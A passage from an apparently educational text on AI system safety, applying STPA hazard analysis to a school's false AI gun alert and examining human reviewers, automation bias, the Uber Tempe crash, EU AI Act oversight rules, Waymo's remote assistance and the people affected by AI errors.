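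To find out why someone might do this, the analyst looks at the controller's *process model*, or picture of the current situation. Thomas (2024), the co-author of the handbook, gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer should switch off the thruster after landing. The legs vibrate as they unfold in mid-air, a sensor registers this as touchdown, and the computer switches off the thruster too early. The rule was sound, but the computer applied it to false information. Likewise, a principal who believes there is a gun at her school has good reason to call for help, but this principal's belief was eleven minutes out of date.

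Applied to Kenwood, the four steps give something like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Losses | An attacker shoots someone. Police shoot a student. Police detain an unarmed student at gunpoint. |
| 1. Hazards | There is a gun at the school and nobody who could respond knows. Police believe that an unarmed student has a gun. |
| 2. Control structure | Two routes lead to the police, one through the safety staff and one through the principal. Only the first includes a check of the image by trained staff. |
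| 3. Action not given | Safety staff do not call the police about a real gun. Nobody tells the precinct that an alert is no longer live. |
| 3. Action wrongly given | The principal reports a cancelled alert as a current threat. |
| 3. Action mistimed | Someone reports a real gun 13 minutes after the alert. |
| 3. Wrong duration | Officers keep students in handcuffs after finding no weapon. |
| 4. Scenarios | The enlarged image hides the cancellation. The principal cannot reach the safety staff. She does not know that her copy is only for awareness. The precinct cannot see the status of the alert. |

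Not all of these possibilities happened, but the entry about timing shows a second problem with the principal's call. If the gun had been real and the safety staff had cancelled the alert by mistake, the police would have arrived 19 minutes after the camera detected the gun. The second route was therefore a poor backup as well as a source of false alarms.

Police officers went to the school looking for an armed person even though one of their department's employees had helped to cancel the alert and ten had received the original notification. Some people in an organisation can have information that doesn't reach the colleagues who need it.

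After the fourth step, the analyst turns the scenarios into safety requirements. If an enlarged image can hide a cancellation, the image should show whether the alert is live. If the precinct cannot see the alert's status, it needs a way to check. In *Omnilert*, a page about the case, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert before they send anyone.

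The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app rather than text messages, so that everybody sees alerts in the same format, that the district review how many people receive them, and that training take place twice a year. The district's first response was mostly reminders and retraining, though it later agreed to adopt the recommendations. Retraining is worth doing, but it relies on a frightened person remembering a protocol while looking at what seems to be a gun. She would have less to remember if the picture had "cancelled" written across it in large letters.

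Charles County's experience suggests that the control structure matters. The county, also in Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that principals are not security experts and that the district had had no false positives. He may not count alerts about toys, because he also described sending principals pictures of flagged children so that his team could contact the parents. This is one official's account of his own district, and Baltimore County has many more students. Leaving principals out also has a drawback, since they may have to lock the doors in a real attack. A district could address this by telling them as soon as the safety staff have validated an alert.

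### What a better detector would change

If the software had recognised a snack at Kenwood, the police would not have come. Accuracy matters because each false alert is another chance for the later steps to go wrong. But the available figures suggest that after a large improvement in accuracy, a school district would still have to handle many false alerts.

Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports two findings by the inspector general. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software had flagged. Of the alerts that did reach the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same flags, then out of every 10,000:

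- about 400 reached the school district
- fewer than 4 required the police.

Suppose an improved detector raised a tenth as many needless alerts and still caught every case that required the police. The district would receive about 40 needless alerts for at most 4 necessary ones. At least nine in ten alerts would still not need the police, and the district would depend as much as before on people cancelling those alerts and on others noticing the cancellations.

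The students' complaint treats the inspector general's figure as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, since some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The complaint also alleges that the software gave a 90% probability that there was a gun at Kenwood. Taken at face value, this means that nine out of ten alerts with such a score would involve a gun. The inspector general's figure casts doubt on that, because fewer than one alert in a hundred needed a police response, although high scores may be rarer and more reliable than the average.

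With better detection, police would less often believe that an unarmed student has a gun, and the system would catch more of the guns that cameras can see. It would not protect a student carrying a realistic toy, whom even an excellent detector might flag. Nor would it help the precinct learn that an alert has been cancelled, or stop police from handcuffing a flagged student's friends along with him. The same sequence could happen without any AI if a parent phoned the principal about a "gun" that was really an umbrella.

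Some guns will also remain out of view. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how the system is limited by camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. If these allegations are right, better software could help in poor lighting, but not when a gun is inside a bag.

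With the same software, raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases the number of missed guns. If false alarms became very rare, staff might also scrutinise each alert less. This is a form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.

### Counting wrongful armed detention as a loss

Omnilert says its technology is meant to identify visible firearms before anyone fires a shot. Suppose an analyst based the first step only on this purpose and listed a single loss, an attacker shooting someone at the school. In that analysis, a false alert would only take up a few minutes of staff time, so Omnilert's reviewers should forward anything doubtful. Sending the alert to fifteen people would also look like a sensible precaution, because one of them might notice what the others had missed.

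If the analyst adds "police detain an unarmed student at gunpoint", forwarding a doubtful image now carries a risk to the person in it. Every recipient who can call the police is a backup but could also cause a wrongful detention. The analysis also has to cover what happens after the call, including what the precinct tells its officers and how they approach a group of teenagers. At this stage, dispatchers should tell officers when a report began with an AI alert, as the Lawyers' Committee recommends.

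A careful analyst might find some of this without listing wrongful detention as a loss, because armed officers who expect a gunman could shoot someone. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the boys feared one false move could get them killed, and an officer later thanked them for not running away. But if the list includes only deaths and injuries, the evening counts as a near miss at worst. The Baltimore County police said that the incident was "safely resolved". Adding wrongful detention to the list makes the evening a loss, and the district and the police should investigate it as one.

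The longer list of losses doesn't settle how much weight each should have. The district and Councilman Julian Jones, who had asked for a review, say that Omnilert has captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes. Someone who believes that preventing one shooting would justify many wrongful detentions would at least have to defend that trade-off openly, and would still have no reason to accept detentions that a clearer text message could prevent.

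### What the parties dispute

Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended. In a narrow sense this is plausible, because the software is meant to detect possible guns and pass them to people, and it did. The company's spokesperson said that the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that most people would still think so. The inspector general gave a slightly different explanation, that the software had reacted mainly to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Police showed Allen the picture, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has not shared the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge.

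The "worked as intended" defence is weaker if it covers the people involved as well as the software. Omnilert's service includes human reviewers, who verified the image as a likely gun before forwarding it. The complaint accuses the company of negligence. It is also hard to say that the district's part worked, since its principal reported a threat that its safety staff had already dismissed.

The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects only objects and does not use race or gender, according to The Baltimore Banner. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He doubts that the technology performs well on people with dark skin.

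The inspector general's reasoning does not rule this out. Like the pymetrics hiring models, a detector that ignores race could still produce worse results for some groups, for instance if it is worse at telling a dark object from a dark hand. To find out, someone would have to compare false alert rates across groups of students. Davis suspects bias but has not offered such evidence, so whether the software is biased seems to be an open question. He also asked whether the principal would have contacted the authorities if the boys had been white, which testing the software could not answer.

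The police said their officers responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had. The students allege that the stop and searches were unlawful, and that officers handcuffed all four of them although the alert concerned only Allen. They also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active. The principal told investigators that she had tried to contact safety staff, though it is unclear whether she did so before or after the call. In *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), the students' lawyers add that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts.

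The case may help decide whether a vendor is liable for a false alarm (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). The students seek damages and want the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. All three are changes to the control structure, and a more accurate detector alone would not meet the students' demands.

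### Limits of the method

Hazard analysis is easier for Kenwood than for a new system, because everyone already knows what went wrong. An analyst in 2023 would probably have asked how each recipient learns of a cancellation. She might not have guessed that zooming in on a phone would hide a text message, but a trial with a few principals and their phones might have revealed the problem.

There is some evidence that the method finds problems in practice. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects and concluded that the same analysis done at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging for so little labour, but they made that judgement in hindsight.

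The results depend heavily on the analyst's skill. The handbook sets out the steps, but two teams could draw different control structures for the same school and find different scenarios. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas says that becoming proficient takes training and practice with a qualified instructor. His *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck on the last step, and proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. A formal structure can show that nobody has considered late feedback to the precinct, for example, but it cannot help if the analyst left a controller out of the control structure.

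STPA also gives no probabilities, in keeping with Leveson's preference for constraints. But a district with a limited budget needs to know which problems to fix first, and whether a gun detector prevents enough harm to justify its false alarms. To decide, it needs counts of alerts, detentions and missed weapons, and a judgment of how bad each outcome is.

The result also depends on whom the analyst consults. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), these are typically designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators. At Kenwood that would mean Omnilert, the district and the police. Students could have added that teams wait outside and eat after practice, and parents might have listed armed detention as a loss before the system went live. The four steps allow an analyst to consult them, but the method is demanding for outsiders. Even in that paper's project,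 which set out to map systems with a wider group, the researchers asked participants to concentrate on the control structure and used their answers in a full analysis later.

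## What operators can and cannot do as a safeguard

Organisations that have doubts about a model often have a person review its output before anyone acts on it, hoping that she will stop its mistakes. Kenwood High School had several such reviewers, but armed police still came because the principal reported an alert that others had cancelled. A reviewer makes a system safer only if she notices the model's mistakes and rarely replaces its right answers with wrong ones. Both depend heavily on the work the organisation gives her, which sometimes includes tasks that people do badly.

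### The work that automation leaves behind

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied industrial process control, described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave people to monitor the machine and do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator has to take over at the hardest moments, with little recent practice, after hours in which nothing happened. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the training an operator needs.

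People also understand events less well when they watch a system than when they control it. Researchers call an operator's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next *situation awareness*. A driver who is steering gains it without trying, because she has to look at the road. Someone behind the wheel of a self-driving car can lose it without noticing, and in an emergency she must first work out what is happening. At 45 miles an hour, the car travels about 20 metres in each second this takes. According to Visual Expert, a website on human factors, even fairly short periods of monitoring a highly automated vehicle make people less vigilant and slower to respond.

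### One error a week

A caseworker at a benefits agency who reviews 200 recommendations a day from a model that errs once in 1,000 cases receives, on average, one wrong recommendation in a five-day week. If the errors fall at random, more than a third of her weeks contain none. Even if she works eight hours without a break, she has less than two and a half minutes per case.

If an AI system's recommendations are right 99.9% of the time, an operator who approves them all unread will be right just as often. A conscientious colleague who reads every file will approve nearly as many, so their manager cannot tell from approval rates which of them would catch an error. Neither operator learns much from experience, because they hear about an error they let through only if someone complains. *The Missing Variable* gives complacency as an example of emergence, because it can arise when a very reliable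 machine is combined with untrained, inattentive operators.

Reading more sceptically has a cost too. Suppose the caseworker catches nine in ten of the model's errors but also wrongly overrules one in 100 of its correct recommendations. Each week she removes 0.9 errors on average and adds about ten. In general, her review reduces the number of errors only if

d × e > f × (1 − e)

where *e* is the model's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that she corrects, and *f* is the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrules. With this model she would have to overrule fewer than about one correct recommendation in 1,100. With a model that errs in one case out of ten, she could overrule almost one in ten and still break even.

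The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Catching one wrongful refusal of a benefit may be worth several needless delays, especially if "overruling" only means asking a second person to look. But an agency that has never measured *d* and *f* does not know whether its reviewers help. It could measure them by adding cases whose answers it already knows to the reviewers' work, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. This would also give reviewers some practice at finding errors.

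A less accurate model gives its reviewers plenty of practice but may cause *alarm fatigue*, the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, to a device that keeps raising false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Someone who investigated every alert would find about seven false alarms for each real case. Ignoring the alerts would be understandable, though these figures do not measure how often staff did so. Staff also could not easily have discovered how poor the model was, because each of them saw one patient at a time.

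### Automation bias

A reviewer who examines every case may still be swayed by the model's answer. Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest on this point. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale and were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the product, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

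| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The size of the effect would probably be different in hospitals, because no patient depended on these readings and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use.

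Automation bias also includes missing what the machine did not flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of errors, but it gives reason to doubt that a second reviewer can only add to what the first has found.

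Training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong AI advice. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. Some of what people call automation bias may therefore be a more general habit of deferring to advice.

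### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer practised. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues appeared to find this in experienced doctors within three months. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun to use AI that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, but they used it in only some examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It measured the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

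That share fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study was observational and did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that the two groups of patients differed. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall harder to attribute to differences between the patients. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

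A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
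|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse or better afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If doctors come to rely on the prompts and then readjust, the loss would be temporary. The two studies also used different measures, and some of the inexperienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase.

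Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore possible but not established, and it needs more study. It also has to be weighed against the benefits of AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. A temporary loss of skill matters little to a patient whose doctor has working AI, unless the hospital expects the doctor to catch what the AI misses, which requires the skill she may be losing.

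### Where people and AI do well together

The best evidence for pairing people with AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this or to screening in which AI first scored the images for risk. About 90% of the AI group's images then went to a single radiologist and the riskiest went to two, and the AI also gave the radiologists decision support. The final results appear in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and Sánchez summarises them alongside the earlier ones:

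| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial shows that AI did not make this outcome appreciably worse. It did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. Radiologists also found more cancers with AI in everyday practice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

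The MASAI trial compared radiologists working with and without AI. No group had its images read by AI alone, so the trial does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a British study, comes closer to measuring this. It used the records of 50,000 women, replaced the second radiologist with AI, and had 22 readers settle the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. The readers corrected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancers were found later. Overall, the arrangement did about as well as two human readers.

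*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

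This is an average over very different tasks, and both people's habits and the models have changed since 2023. But a trial by Goh and colleagues fits the pattern. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases with ordinary reference material, and some also had GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. Sánchez suggests that the gain depends on how much work it takes to check the AI's answer. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits both the mammography and the GPT-4 results.

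The breast-screening trials are consistent with the meta-analysis because they tested whether AI improves on people. An organisation that adds a reviewer as a safeguard needs to know whether the reviewer will improve on the AI, and often people do not.

### What a reviewer needs

These findings suggest that an effective reviewer needs competence, time, information that does not come from the model, authority to overrule the model, and freedom from punishment for overruling it.

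Reviewers need independent information because, with only a score, they can do little more than judge whether it looks plausible. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. Any image that the AI scored above a threshold went to a conference of readers, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could not bias the first reading, and a cancer missed by one of the three could still reach the conference if another flagged it. However, this design saves no reading time at the first stage.

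A competent operator knows both the subject and how the model tends to fail. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals learn much of this from one another, and that a confident-looking score may discourage them from asking a colleague. She recommends that organisations support the relationships among reviewers, and between reviewers, developers and the people their decisions affect. She does not measure the effect, but her advice takes little effort to follow. Explanations of a model's output are less certain to help, because a persuasive one can increase trust in a wrong answer.

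An organization can easily grant operators time and authority on paper, but their workload may keep them from using either. The caseworker with 200 files a day may have full power to reject any recommendation, but if she spends 20 minutes on a doubtful one, she uses up the time for eight or nine files and has to rush others or miss her target.

Penalties can come from the law as well as from managers. Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor. Sánchez endorses a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. It is important that they explain both decisions, because if rejecting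 a recommendation takes a written justification and accepting it takes one click, doctors who disagree with the AI are penalised with extra work.

Meeting all five conditions is expensive and may use up the savings that led the organisation to buy the model. MASAI is encouraging because it reduced the radiologists' work while a qualified person still read every image.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

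On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was in the driver's seat to take over if anything went wrong. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

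1. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact.
2. The software tracked her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.
3. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late for the braking it was designed to do. Uber had ruled out emergency braking in this situation and relied on the operator.
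4. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about one second before impact.
5. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had also deactivated the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing them.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Visual Expert calls it surprising that the board accepted the evidence on vigilance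 and still named the operator's inattention as the cause.

The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Prosecutors had already said Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports.

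The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when a system they had limited control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator.

The term fits the outcome in Tempe better than it fits Vasquez's position. She could see the road without relying on the software, and she had a steering wheel and brakes. The NTSB ruled out her experience and knowledge of the system as factors, and found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive. She also chose to look at her phone. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, had gone from two operators in each car to one, and did too little to check that the remaining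 operator was watching. A different operator might have behaved better that night, but across a fleet of test cars, someone was likely to look away eventually. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's software was driving, which protects pedestrians even when an operator is distracted.

In addition to the five conditions for a reviewer, an operator who must watch continuously therefore needs a task that keeps her attention, or a machine that can at least brake without her.

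### Article 14 and the case against oversight rules

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing. Article 14 obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it is behaving abnormally
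- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Where a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions time or protection from punishment, although "support" could cover both.

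These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as a tool for screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

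Article 14 mentions automation bias, which most such rules do not. But the trial of doctors trained in AI suggests that being aware of a bias does not remove it. A provider could supply a clear interface, a warning and a stop button without anyone testing whether reviewers catch errors.

Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, thinks that requiring people to oversee these algorithms can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because they promise a safeguard. An agency can respond to criticism that a tool is inaccurate or unfair by saying that a person makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person for approving a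 bad recommendation.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and then to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public and its representatives would review both before the agency went ahead. This seems right where an agency presents a reviewer as its answer to known errors, since the agency can test that claim using the *d* and *f* of the caseworker example. Such testing costs money, so a small town might do it badly. Green's argument also doesn't show that agencies should do without reviewers. A caseworker who misses most of the model's errors may still be the only person a claimant can tell that her file is wrong.

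### Would it be safer to remove the operator?

If people supervise machines badly and sometimes make the machines' decisions worse, one option is to let the machines work alone. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI system detected eye disease without a specialist checking its results and met the trial's accuracy targets. The strongest evidence for this option comes from robotaxis.

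Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its crash counts next to an estimate of what average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages work out at roughly these numbers:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 |
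| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must by law file with the regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The estimate for human drivers excludes freeways, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, since at the average US rate human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance. But these limits seem unlikely to account for a 95% reduction in serious crashes, so taking the human driver out has very probably made people safer on the roads where Waymo operates.

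This supports full automation over an ordinary driver. It is not direct evidence about a driver with good automatic braking, or about an operator like Vasquez who supervises unfinished software. The Tempe crash suggests that such supervision can be especially dangerous, because the software cannot yet drive on its own and the person has stopped paying attention.

Removing the driver still leaves other people in the system. Riders depend on the car without taking part in the driving, pedestrians never agreed to deal with it, and remote staff help it in uncertain situations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether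 this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The remote assistant had the kind of job Bainbridge described, made up of the tasks that automation leaves over. The assistant was more than 1,000 miles away, received only the cases that were hard for the software, and gave a wrong answer that made a safely stopped car start moving. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. Remote staff can also be useful. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

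Outsiders cannot tell how much self-driving cars depend on remote workers. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey in which Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often these workers intervene. Markey also found that a substantial share of Waymo's remote workers had no US driving licence. The same article reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. It also reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled car, which meant that a person affected by the system had to do an operator's work without having agreed to it.

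Crash figures do not include cars that pass a school bus without hitting a child. Waymo told the US road safety regulator that it had finished correcting its school bus software on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the reported completion date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the inquiry is not a finding, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

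Removing the operator is easier to justify for driving than for most decisions governments and employers make about people. People usually find out about injury crashes quickly, and there are good records of how often human drivers have them. A benefits agency rarely has comparable information about its errors. A claimant whom a model wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake, so the agency could remove its caseworkers, see no rise in recorded errors, and conclude that it had not needed them.

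## Affected people and the harms that accuracy figures hide

A model that wrongly refuses someone a benefit harms her even if she never learns of the mistake. It may also harm her children, if the family then cannot pay the rent. Accuracy, the usual measure of a model, is the share of cases in which the output was right. It does not show who was harmed by the errors, or how badly.

### Who counts as affected

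The subjects of a decision, such as the job applicants a classifier scores, are the easiest to identify. Bystanders are people the system affects without assessing them. At Kenwood High School, the alert concerned only Taki Allen, but his friends say police handcuffed them too.

A decision about one person also affects their relatives, because they share a home and an income. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly made many parents repay their childcare benefits. The finance ministry now runs separate compensation schemes for those parents' children, former partners and bereaved relatives (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Milton Moreira Moreno told an inquiry by the lower house of the Dutch parliament that he had to start work at fourteen because his family would otherwise have had nothing to eat (Tweede Kamer, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024).

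The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know that AI is being used in a way that affects their rights. They cannot complain about a use of AI they do not know about, so an organisation that measures harm by counting complaints will underestimate the number of people it has harmed.

An analyst still has to limit whom to include, and can reasonably stop when adding another person no longer suggests a new precaution. Suppose an agency suspends a mother's childcare benefit and she can no longer pay her childminder, who loses a quarter of her income. The childminder never applied for anything, but she is affected, and the agency could protect her by continuing to pay the benefit while it checks the claim. The childminder's landlord may also lose money if she falls behind with the rent, but the same precaution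 would protect him, so adding him to the analysis would not change the design. The analyst may misjudge when to stop, since the landlord might know of a problem that nobody else has thought of.

### Which harms safety should cover

System safety concentrated on physical harm as it spread through industries such as nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that this worked because almost everyone agrees that injuries are bad, and engineers can observe and count them. Older machines also followed fixed rules in a single domain, which limited the other kinds of harm they could do.

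Governments and researchers have called for a wider definition of AI safety because AI can do other kinds of harm. When the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the issues relevant to safety. Alondra Nelson and Seth Lazar argued in *Science* that making advanced AI safe includes reducing risks to human rights and social justice.

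Fearnley and colleagues accept that considering only physical harm is too narrow, but they would not add *systemic* harms, or widespread damage to communities or institutions. Such harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so established methods for identifying and evaluating risks do not work well on them. Another worry is that a wider definition would overload the discipline. The journalist Reed Albergotti compared it to making the US workplace safety regulator responsible for discrimination and layoffs.

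They propose adding psychological harm instead. Social media regulation offers a precedent, since the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and psychologists already have ways of measuring distress. The proposal covers any emotional or mental suffering, even frustration, but a system would be unsafe only if the risk of such harm were unacceptable. One of their examples is Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with NHS patients. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians may see only difficult ones and burn out sooner.

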